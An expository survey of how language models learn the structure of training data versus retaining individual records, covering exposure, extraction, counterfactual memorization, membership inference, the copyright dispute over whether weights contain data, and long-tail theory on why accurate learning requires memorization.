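# Learning the structure of data without retaining its content in language models

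## What structure and content mean in a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, which often includes personal information such as contact details, passwords, medical notes and private messages. The model learns regularities from this information, such as how many digits a phone number has or how a company forms its email addresses. It may also memorize individual items, such as one person's phone number. Researchers in privacy and machine learning study whether a model can learn the regularities without the individual items, how to tell whether it has, and what must be given up to keep the individual items out.

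### Next-token training and surprise

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The training procedure takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the passage, and shifts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability. It then does the same for the rest of the training text, often more than once.

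This procedure treats every token alike. The training error falls whether the model gets better at predicting the hyphen in a phone number or the number's last digit. The basic objective doesn't distinguish general knowledge, such as the hyphen, from someone's private information, such as the digit.

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

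P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

For long strings these products become very small, so researchers take the negative base-2 logarithm, which is measured in bits. A string with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. Information theorists call this quantity surprisal. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early study of how neural networks retain rare training text, calls it log-perplexity and describes it as how "surprised" the model is by the string. Bits are convenient because multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits. A compression program that uses the model's predictions needs about that many bits to write the string down, so a lower number means the model already supplies more of the string.

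### Structure, content and retention

A record is one item of training data, such as a document, a message or a person's entry in a directory. Structure is what many records share, while content is specific to one record and cannot be worked out from the others. A secret is a short piece of content that would do harm if disclosed, such as a password or an identity number. Retention means that the trained model holds more information about a record than the structure supplies. Researchers mostly call this memorization, though the term's exact meaning depends on how they measure it.

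Carlini and colleagues base their tests on the same division. They write a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits, which serves as the structure, and fill the blanks with random values, which serve as the content. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of information in any dataset: patterns that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and randomness that it cannot predict. One example of the second kind is a configuration file full of randomly generated API keys, the long strings that programs use as passwords. A model can learn the length of such keys and the characters they use. Almost nothing else it could learn would help it predict the next key, so any further information it holds about a key from its training data is retention.

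Retained content can be measured in bits. Suppose a company's phone numbers are identical except for the last four digits, and every ending is equally likely. A model that has learned only this structure gives each number a probability of 1/10,000, so encoding a number takes 13.3 bits. If a second model, prompted with Anna's name, gives her actual number a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes only 1 bit. The structure accounts for none of the difference, so the second model holds 12.3 bits about Anna's record.

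| What the model has learned | Probability of Anna's number | Bits needed | Bits held about her record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure only | 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 0 |
| The structure and her last two digits | 1/100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Enough to be right half the time | 1/2 | 1 | 12.3 |
| The whole number, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 13.3 |

A language model can retain content to different degrees. It can hold half of a phone number, or hold all of it so weakly that the model produces the right digits in only one of several attempts.

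The subtraction matters more than the raw score because a low score may simply mean that the text is ordinary. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower score than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) turn the subtraction into a formal definition, in which a reference model represents the structure. In their illustration, a training example gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, and a model that can do arithmetic could produce all 31 digits without storing anything about that example.

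### Where the line blurs

Structure and content are easy to separate in phone numbers, because their endings are arbitrary, but harder to separate in email addresses. If a company forms its addresses as firstname.lastname@company, a model that has learned the rule can produce Anna's address correctly without ever having seen it. Suppose nine in ten employees follow the rule. A model with only the structure then gives Anna's address a probability of about 0.9, which leaves about 0.15 bits of content for any model to retain. If her colleague's address is a nickname and a birth year, nearly all of it is content, because the rule does little to predict it.

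A model can work out an email address from its structure without having memorised it, which makes leakage hard to measure. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested the GPT-Neo models on addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's emails. They excluded Enron's own addresses, which follow such a plain first-name, last-name pattern that a correct answer would not show memorisation. That left 3,238 addresses at other organisations. When the prompt gave the target's domain and five example addresses from it, the largest model got 1,200 right, while a simple hand-written rule given the same help got 1,517. All but 17 of the model's correct answers followed standard patterns.

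Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found the same thing across 32 languages. They prompted multilingual models with people's names and asked for their email addresses. Roughly 80% of the few correct answers were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign closely matched the name in the prompt. For languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin letters. The models could also correctly produce addresses they had not seen in training when the prompt gave strong enough clues.

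These results show that a correct output is weak evidence of retention when the answer is guessable. The model may still have retained the answer, since a model that knows the rule and also holds the particular address would give the same output as one that knows only the rule. Giving a stranger Anna's address harms her just as much when the model guesses it, even though the model then holds almost nothing about her record. Preventing retention therefore protects people against disclosure of retained data, but not against inference from general patterns.

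### Layers of structure

Structure has several layers. The outermost is format, such as the number of digits in a phone number or the @ sign in an email address. The next is common values, such as gmail.com or the area codes that most customers share. The deepest is the links between fields. A name predicts an email address, a department may predict the first digit of an extension, and the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others by a fixed formula.

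Each layer of structure that a model learns reduces the number of bits needed to encode a record, without the model retaining that record. Suppose that everyone in Anna's department has an extension beginning with 4. A model that has learned only this pattern must choose among 1,000 endings, which takes about 10 bits. Measured against that baseline, the model that gives her number a probability of 1/2 retains 9 bits about her, rather than the 12.3 bits measured when the baseline omits the pattern. Its weights and answers are the same under both baselines, but more of the answer now counts as structure. A baseline that leaves out a layer of structure will therefore overstate retention.

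The prompt can supply structure too. Luo and colleagues inspected the cases in which their models completed a phone number correctly. In many of them, the preceding text already showed most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. In a few Russian cases, the person's email address contained the phone number.

There may be no final layer, because whether data look random depends on the observer's computing power, as Finzi and colleagues stress. For example, a good pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short key into a long string that is perfectly regular but looks like noise to anyone without the key. A claim about retention is therefore always relative to a stated baseline.

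### Whether weights "contain" training data

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how to describe a model that can reproduce a training document. In *The Files are in the Computer*, a legal essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. They argue, largely by elimination, that the memorized text is in the model. If a short prompt produces a long passage that the prompt did not include, the passage can only have come from the weights. They compare extraction, which means getting a model to output its training data, to the way physicists confirm that black holes exist by indirect measurement.

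The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this line of thought by suggesting that a toothpick also contains the *New York Times*, given exact enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions would then contain the whole message. A program that repeats its prompt can output any text but has memorized none of it. Language models are different because most texts cannot be extracted from them, so it is informative when one can be. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when prompted with a snippet from its opening. The model was also trained on the novel *Sandman Slim*, but when prompted with that book's opening, it generated a plausible but different story.

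Google takes the other side in a footnote to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far any one training sequence can influence the result, in which the researchers detected no memorization. They accept that a model is in certain cases statistically able to generate its training data, but they write that it "memorizes attributes of its training data" and deny that it "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy. Lemley and Cooper concede that weights do not hold discrete copies as a database does, and that even the people who build models generally cannot say where a given item is stored.

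The wording matters in copyright law because, if weights contain a copy of a book, distributing the model may amount to distributing the book. Courts have split on this point. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court found in 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images.

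The two sides also ask for different evidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann's camp accepts extraction but has become stricter about what counts. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) require a comparison with similar text that the model was not trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from outside it. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorization.

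In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) defend a position similar to Google's, but they also propose a test for what counts as a copy, which Google's footnote lacks. They call it uncontroversial that a trained model encodes information about its training data. For a model to contain a copy of a work, though, they think a neutral procedure should be able to extract it, much as any PDF reader opens a PDF file, without help from someone who already knows what to look for. An encrypted file to which nobody has the key holds all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy of it. They accept that some models would meet the test, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with its stored training examples and so plainly contains its data. They object that researchers in existing extraction studies supply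 too much, for example by prompting with passages from the book they hope to recover.

Lemley and Cooper answer that a prompt affects whether retained text becomes visible, not whether training put it there. On the narrow question of retention, their argument is stronger, provided that someone has subtracted what the prompt and the structure supply. Anna's name in a prompt does not include her phone number, so the 12.3 bits must come from the weights, whatever one calls those bits. Haviv and colleagues say they are asking a different question, and they list phone numbers and keys among the things a model can expose without infringing any copyright. A leaked password matters to its owner whether or not the weights were legally a copy of it.

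### Why the distinction matters for sensitive records

An organisation that trains a model on sensitive records usually wants it to learn their structure. A hospital wants a model that can read and write clinical notes, but has no use for one that can recite a particular patient's. An email provider wants a model that suggests useful ways to finish a sentence. Carlini and colleagues worked with Google on Smart Compose, which was trained on millions of users' emails. Anything it retained from one person's messages could in principle have appeared in another user's suggestions.

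The risk extends to organisations that never set out to use private data. Sinha and colleagues note that the huge text collections used for general training contain sensitive information even after filtering. They add that the risk grows when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then probe them without limit.

If a model can learn the structure of a hospital's records without retaining their content, the hospital could share the model with people who have no right to see the records. If it cannot, the model needs the same protection as the records, and deleting a patient's file from the hospital's database would not remove whatever the model had retained from it.

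## Tests that separate a learned pattern from a retained record

Whether the hospital can share its model depends on how much of its training data the model retained. Researchers have several tests for this, but they can give different results for the same model, and each can give a positive result for reasons other than retention.

A sound test should distinguish the structure-only model from the retaining model. For example, the structure-only model has learned just the pattern of the company's phone numbers, so it gives Anna's number a probability of 1/10,000. The retaining model gives it 1/2, and so holds 12.3 bits of information about her record.

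### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues measure retention by planting a random artificial secret, which they call a canary, in the training data. After training the model as usual, they use the model to score every value the secret could have had and sort the values from most to least likely. The canary's position in the list is its rank.

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank)

Suppose Anna's number is the canary. There are 10,000 possible endings, so exposure can't exceed 13.3 bits. The retaining model ranks her number first and reaches that maximum. In the structure-only model, her number's rank is random, so the median exposure is 1 bit. An exposure of 10 would require a rank of 10 or better, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 cases. Someone guessing at random would need about 5,000 tries to find her number, while someone following the model's ranking would need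 as many tries as the number's rank.

Exposure depends on how the model ranks the possible values, not on how far apart their probabilities are. A model that gave Anna's number a probability of 1/5,000, and spread the rest evenly, would also rank it first, so its exposure would be 13.3 bits even though the model holds only 1 bit about her. Carlini and colleagues saw a similar gap with the canary "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked it first among a billion possibilities and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the most likely first digit after the prompt was 0, so a user who simply let the model write would not have seen the canary. In Google's Smart Compose, the researchers inserted a canary 10,000 times and its exposure reached only 10, far too low for their extraction methods to find it.

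The list of alternatives can also make a learned pattern look like retention. If everyone in Anna's department has an ending that starts with 4, a model that has learned this pattern will place her number in the top 1,000. That gives an exposure of at least 3.3 bits without any retention. Ranking her number only against others that start with 4 corrects for this. In *TRAP*, a study of fine-tuning on private records, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rank each real value against up to 63 others of the same type. Exposure then can't exceed 6 bits, and they warn against comparing scores from lists of different kinds or sizes. Random canaries have no hidden structure, but they only show what a training procedure does with secrets of that kind, not what it did with Anna's number.

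### Extraction from a true prefix

A more direct test is to see whether the model outputs the record. The tester splits a training example into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and checks whether the output matches the suffix exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, often with 50 tokens in each part. The prompt has to be the example's actual prefix because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a tester who can choose any prompt can get a model to output almost any string.

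Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely next token. Given Anna's directory entry up to the last four digits, the retaining model would complete her number, while the structure-only model would print a plausible ending with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

The test fails when the suffix is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". They explain the problem with Bayes' rule, where p is the prefix and s is the suffix:

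P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because s is tied to this particular prefix or because s is likely after any prefix. Tiwari and colleagues therefore divide P(s | p) by the average probability of s after other prefixes drawn from the training data. For Anna's number in the retaining model, the ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/10,000, which is 5,000, or 12.3 bits. If her entry instead lists the company switchboard, which the model gives with probability 1/2 after anyone's name, the ratio is 1, or 0 bits.

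The correction is large. In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorized failed their test. Around 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed it, even though each of those appears only once in the training data.

Dividing an ending's probability after its own prompt by its probability after other prompts filters out common endings, but not endings that can be inferred from the prompt. A model that has learned the company's email rule gives Anna's address a high probability after her name and a low one after other names, so the ratio would be large even if the model had only applied the rule. The ratio works better for random digits than for anything that a name helps to predict.

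### Probabilistic extraction

Greedy decoding can also miss retained text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but the correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so the output diverged from the suffix there and never returned to it. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities produced the full suffix 16.2% of the time.

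Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. They multiply the probabilities of the suffix tokens, each given the true text before it, to get p_z, the chance of producing the whole suffix in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ

For the retaining model, p_z is 1/2, so ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing Anna's number at least once. The tester can calculate this chance without running the attempts, because one pass through the model gives p_z.

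Greedy decoding misses much of the extractable text by this standard. On 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, it extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited random attempts would extract 9.04%. The method can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

But guessing also succeeds with enough attempts. The structure-only model has an even chance of producing Anna's number after about 6,900 tries. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running their test on spam emails that Pythia had not trained on. If an email counts as recovered when 500,000 attempts have at least a 90% chance of producing it, they would have recovered 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the Enron emails. Spam is only roughly comparable to office email, but the difference in recovery rates is large.

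A language model is very unlikely to produce a long passage by guessing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token suffix as extracted if p_z, the model's probability of generating it from the preceding text, is at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold. The same threshold would be useless for short secrets, because a random guess at a three-digit phone extension already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. For a phone number, p_z means little unless the tester compares it with the chance of a lucky guess.

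### Counterfactual memorization

The tests so far examine one trained model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, instead compare models trained with a record to models trained without it:

mem(x) = average performance on x when x is in the training data − average performance on x when it is not

If performance is measured in bits, Anna's record scores 12.3, because models trained with it encode her number in 1 bit and models trained without it need 13.3. If her email address follows the company rule, its score is close to zero, because the models trained without her record learned the rule from her colleagues' records. The subtraction removes all the structure that models can learn from the remaining records, and nobody has to list that structure in advance.

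*SoK*, a survey of memorization research (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), describes this quantity as a record's influence on its own prediction. The survey distinguishes this influence from overfitting, the point at which further training makes a model worse on new data. Overfitting is measured as an average over a whole dataset, so it can't identify which records a model retained. Memorization also usually begins before overfitting.

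Testing every record separately would take at least one training run per record. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. They scored each document by how much more accurately the models trained on it predicted its tokens than the other models did. An old news item in capital letters scored 0.65, a gap of 65 percentage points in the share of tokens predicted correctly. Two nearly identical stock-option notices scored below 0.04.

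Models can retain content that has a low score. If Anna's number also appears in her email signature, removing only the directory entry changes little, so the entry's score is near zero even though every model in the experiment might output her number. Zhang and colleagues also found low scores for the hardest texts, which the models failed to learn even when trained on them.

A high score can also overstate memorization. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked a model's error on a string left out of its training data. The error fell while the model was learning the language, then rose as it began to memorize other strings. Comparing this model late in training with one that saw the string therefore counts the rise in error as memorization of the string. They instead use the lowest error reached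 by the model trained without the string, which gives a stricter measure. The difference may matter for Zhang and colleagues' figures, since they trained for 60 passes through the data and accuracy on new text began to fall after about five.

Ghosh and colleagues also showed that the order in which a model appears to memorize strings can depend on the measure. They trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three that differed in frequency. Under a fixed error threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after six passes, and the rarest last, after twelve. Both measures that compare the model with one trained without the string reversed this order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so a model can predict it well without training on it.

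### Membership inference

In membership inference, someone who already has a record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. The simplest method is to compute the average log-probability of the record's tokens and call the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers summarize the results by the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member

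An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose the retaining model encodes the numbers in its training data in about 1 bit each and the numbers of later hires in 13.3 bits each. Any threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly, giving an AUC of 1. The structure-only model gives every number the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

Predictable text also causes false alarms here. A new employee whose entry lists the switchboard number would look like a member. Subtracting the score that the record gets from a second model, which did not train on it, reduces this error. The test can also go wrong when members and non-members differ in some other way. If later hires have numbers from a new block, the test may detect the date of hiring instead of membership. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete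 Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, note that existing test sets for membership inference have this kind of flaw.

A successful guess reveals that Anna's entry was in the data, but not her number, which the tester already had. That is harmless if the data is a phone directory, but if it is a cancer clinic's files, her presence may be the most sensitive fact in them.

If a membership inference attack performs poorly on average, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't retained individual records. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models train on too much data for the membership of an average item to be inferred reliably. Unusual items may be easier to identify. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, who were disproportionately from under-represented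 groups.

### Unintended memorization

Morris and colleagues define retention through compression. They take the shortest description of a record that is possible with the help of a reference model, and subtract the shortest description possible with the help of both the reference and the trained model. The difference is what they call unintended memorization. No program can find the shortest description in general, so they estimate it from probabilities:

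bits retained = log₂ max(P_model(x), P_ref(x)) − log₂ P_ref(x)

With the structure-only model as the reference, the retaining model again scores 12.3 bits on Anna's number. The maximum in the formula keeps the score from going below zero. If the trained model predicts a record worse than the reference does, the reference alone gives the shorter description and the trained model saves no bits. Unlike counterfactual memorization, the definition applies to a single finished model, however it was trained.

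Their example of the value of 2¹⁰⁰ shows how much measured memorization depends on the reference model. The number's 31 digits would take 103 bits to encode if they were random. A correct answer from the trained model counts as almost no memorization if the reference can do arithmetic, but as up to 103 bits if the reference can't multiply, even if the trained model computed the answer.

A reference that contains too much information causes the opposite error. Morris and colleagues measure a model's total capacity on random strings, where they know the true distribution and use it as the reference. For ordinary text, they use a larger model trained on a much larger collection that includes the smaller model's training data. If the larger model has itself retained a record, subtracting its contribution hides the smaller model's retention of that record.

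### One comparison with different references

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that most of these measures make the same comparison. Each takes the probability that a trained model gives to the true tokens and sets it against a reference. In its general form, the score is the average over the tokens in question of

log P_model(token) − log P_ref(token)

Exposure compares the secret with the other values it could have had. Tiwari and colleagues compare the model with itself after other prompts, and counterfactual memorization compares it with models trained without the record. A basic extraction test or a simple membership test uses a fixed cutoff, which is why predictable text misleads both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train a second model on the other half of the same dataset, so they need only two models instead of hundreds.

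The reference determines what counts as structure. Suppose Anna's number has ten digits, the first three are a city code, and the endings of all numbers in her department start with 4. The model that retained her number still gives the whole number a probability of 1/2.

| Reference | Probability of Anna's full number | Bits counted as retained |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing over ten digits | 1 in 10 billion | 32.2 |
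| A general model that knows the city code | 1 in 10 million | 22.3 |
| A model that knows the company's numbers | 1 in 10,000 | 12.3 |
| A model that also knows the department's pattern | 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 |
| A model that has itself retained her number | 1/2 | 0 |

Only the fourth row gives the right answer under these assumptions. The first three count parts of the number that the model could have learned from other people's records, and the last counts nothing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise point out that when the reference is a general model, a model that has only learned its task well seems to be memorizing, even on records it has never seen. The best reference is a model trained on similar records but none of Anna's.

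The measures share a common formula but aren't interchangeable, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn. A record can have high exposure and still be hard to extract, like the Smart Compose canary. It can also be easy to extract but have no counterfactual memorization, like the number that also appears in Anna's signature.

### Text that models complete after its removal

A language model can complete a text verbatim even when every exact copy of that text has been deleted from its training data. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 sequences. When they deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained a new model from scratch,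 it still completed up to 40% of them.

Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages that models could still complete after their removal, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies in every case. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, models could still complete about 1% of the targets. These tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the researchers found no case of a model inventing the text creatively. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment with the model OLMo-2-1B, and many of the passages it completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

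The survivors are therefore of two kinds, which give the same result in an extraction test. A model that continues a count in Roman numerals has learned structure, while one that recites a famous quotation has retained content from a near-copy that the filter missed.

A model can retain a text that is spread across many training examples, even if no single example contains all of it. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each for fine-tuning. In one method, they replaced tokens at random positions. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random.

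The same could happen with Anna's number, which may appear in the directory, in her signature without spaces, and on a form as a bare extension. The model could then still produce the number after the directory entry was removed, so counterfactual memorization of that entry would be near zero. The number would still be content rather than structure, since nobody could work it out from other people's records. The mistake is treating one document as the record when the content belongs to a person. If the tester removes everything that mentions Anna's number, the comparison again gives 12.3 bits.

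### Content that no prompt has drawn out

A model can also retain content that a test fails to find. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes ranging from 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prefixes recovered more of the books in its training data, although the gains levelled off and some passages never appeared. For a novel published after the model was trained, longer prefixes recovered only the copyright notice. The extra passages from the older books were therefore already in the weights, but the shorter prefixes had not elicited them.

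Carlini and colleagues found the same with a planted social security number, 078-05-1120. Once they supplied the opening words and "078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits. A user who didn't know the first digits might have concluded that the model had not retained the number.

Measures based on probability detect more retention than measures based on output. If a model has retained only the last two digits of Anna's number, any single attempt to extract the whole number will probably fail, but unintended memorization is still 6.6 bits, and exposure is at least that high. Probability also depends on the prompt, so if the training record listed Anna by employee number, a test that uses her name might detect nothing.

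A high score against a good reference is strong evidence of retention, but a low score only shows that one test with one prompt found little. Cooper and colleagues call their figures a lower bound partly for this reason. To show that a model has not retained a record, a developer needs either a limit on what training can store or a way to examine the weights directly.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know and what they have access to.

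| Question | Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this way of training retain rare secrets? | Exposure of planted canaries | Control over the training data |
| How many attempts would it take to get Anna's number? | Probabilistic extraction, compared with guessing | The model's probabilities and the true record |
| Is the model's knowledge due to her record? | Counterfactual memorization | Many training runs |
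| Can someone tell that her record was in the data? | Membership inference | Her record, and similar records from inside and outside the data |
| How much does this finished model hold about her? | Unintended memorization | A reference that knows the structure but not her record |

The hospital would need more than one of these tests. Before training on real notes, it could plant canaries in a trial run and change the training method if their exposure is high. After training, it could compare the model's scores for the names, dates and identity numbers in its notes with those from a reference model trained on other patients' notes. It should remove all of a patient's documents from the reference model's training data, not just one. It should also check the highest scores as well as the average, since a model that retains almost nothing about most patients may still retain one patient's full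 record.

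## Theory: when accurate prediction requires retaining particular examples

If the hospital's tests show that its model retained a patient's record, the hospital will want to know whether better training could have prevented it. Mathematical proofs show that, for some kinds of data, any training procedure that predicts new cases about as well as possible must retain particular examples. The assumptions behind these proofs fit some of what language models learn, but fit passwords and other secrets poorly.

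### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why classifiers memorize labels that seem useless for handling new cases. Classifiers are models that assign a label to each input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. They often label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. To reach that training accuracy, they must memorize the labels of unusual and even mislabelled examples. Feldman measures this by applying counterfactual memorization to labels.

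Feldman's argument starts from the fact that real data have what statisticians call a long tail. A few types of example are common, but the many rare types together make up a large share of the data. In photographs of birds, for instance, most combinations of species, angle and setting are rare.

Feldman then assumes that a learner, meaning any training procedure, often can't label a type correctly until it has seen an example of that type. One example may be enough for the learner to label others of the same type. In a dataset of n examples, many types appear only once and are called singletons.

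Memorizing a singleton's label improves predictions if its type makes up about 1 in n of all cases, because the type may well come up again, but it is almost worthless if the type is far rarer. Both kinds of singleton appear once in the training data, and the true frequencies are unknown, so the learner can't distinguish them and must memorize both to keep the useful ones.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the model's error, which is the share of new cases it labels wrongly:

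error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model labels wrongly

The lowest possible error is what the best learner could reach with the same amount of data. The quantity τ₁ is the average share of new cases that belong to a singleton's type:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a type's frequency, and E is the average over the frequencies a type could have. A type appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula gives more weight to frequencies that make a single appearance more likely. The extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next case belongs to the type.

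### A numerical case

To put numbers on one of Feldman's illustrations, suppose a hospital trains a classifier on n = 1,000 patients to predict whether a drug will help. Half of all patients have one of 500 uncommon conditions, and the other half have one of 500,000 very rare conditions. Whether the drug helps depends only on the condition and follows no pattern across conditions.

| Conditions | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Error added by guessing on them |
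|---|---|---|---|
| 500 uncommon | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 9.2 percentage points |
| 500,000 very rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.025 percentage points |

The training data contains about 684 singletons, and the learner can't distinguish the 184 that matter for accuracy from the other 500, which come from very rare conditions. If it memorizes no singletons and guesses instead, it gives wrong answers for an extra 9.2% of new patients. A learner given a list of the very rare conditions could ignore those 500 singletons with almost no loss of accuracy.

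Feldman also calculates a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten possible labels, the minimum error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

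Even when some labels in the data are wrong, memorizing a singleton's recorded label is still the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The benefit shrinks as the label becomes less reliable.

### Evidence and objections

Experiments on image classifiers support the argument. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training data and one in the test data. Removing the training image sharply reduced the model's accuracy on the test image.

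In earlier experiments, some ways of restraining a network reduced its ability to memorize random labels without making it less accurate on real ones, which seems to suggest that accurate prediction doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fit their real training labels almost perfectly. Only two methods produced a slightly worse fit, and both reduced accuracy on new data along with the ability to memorize.

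Limits on memorization tend to reduce accuracy most for small groups. In one of Feldman's calculations, the same cap on memorization added 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points for a group with 10,000. Differential privacy imposes such a cap, so it can also reduce accuracy more on rare data than on common data.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that theories of this kind don't distinguish valid but unusual examples from noise. They describe ways to separate the two, such as checking whether several separately trained models agree on an example. The objection narrows Feldman's conclusion, because such checks might let a learner discard some mislabelled examples. But it doesn't overturn the conclusion, because the checks wouldn't reveal how common a valid type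 is, and all 684 singletons in the hospital example are valid.

Feldman's theorem is about labels, which hold little content. Storing one of ten labels takes at most 3.3 bits, far less than storing a patient's notes.

### When a model must retain whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues proved a stronger result in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021). In some prediction tasks, every learner with near-optimal accuracy must retain almost all the bits of many training examples, including bits irrelevant to the task.

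One of these tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. In it, each of n companies has its own standard contract, written as a string of d random bits. Each training example names a company and gives the opening of its contract, cut off at a random point and with random typing errors. The learner receives n such examples from companies chosen at random, so about 37% of the companies appear exactly once. At test time, the learner is given the opening of a new copy, with different typing errors, and must predict the next bit.

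The typing errors in the training data are irrelevant, because a new copy won't repeat them. But suppose that a contract begins 10110 and the learner's only copy reads 10010. The learner can't detect that the third bit is wrong, and since most bits are correct, its best guess for every position is the bit it saw. The test could stop after any bit and require the next one, so dropping any bit would raise the learner's expected error. It must therefore keep them all, including the wrong one.

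Brown and colleagues make this precise with a two-player game. The sender sees a training example and writes a message, which represents the trained model. The receiver gets the message and the opening bits of a new copy of the example, and must predict the next bit. A receiver who can do this wherever the opening stops could also use the message to reconstruct the example one bit at a time, so the message must hold nearly as much information as the example.

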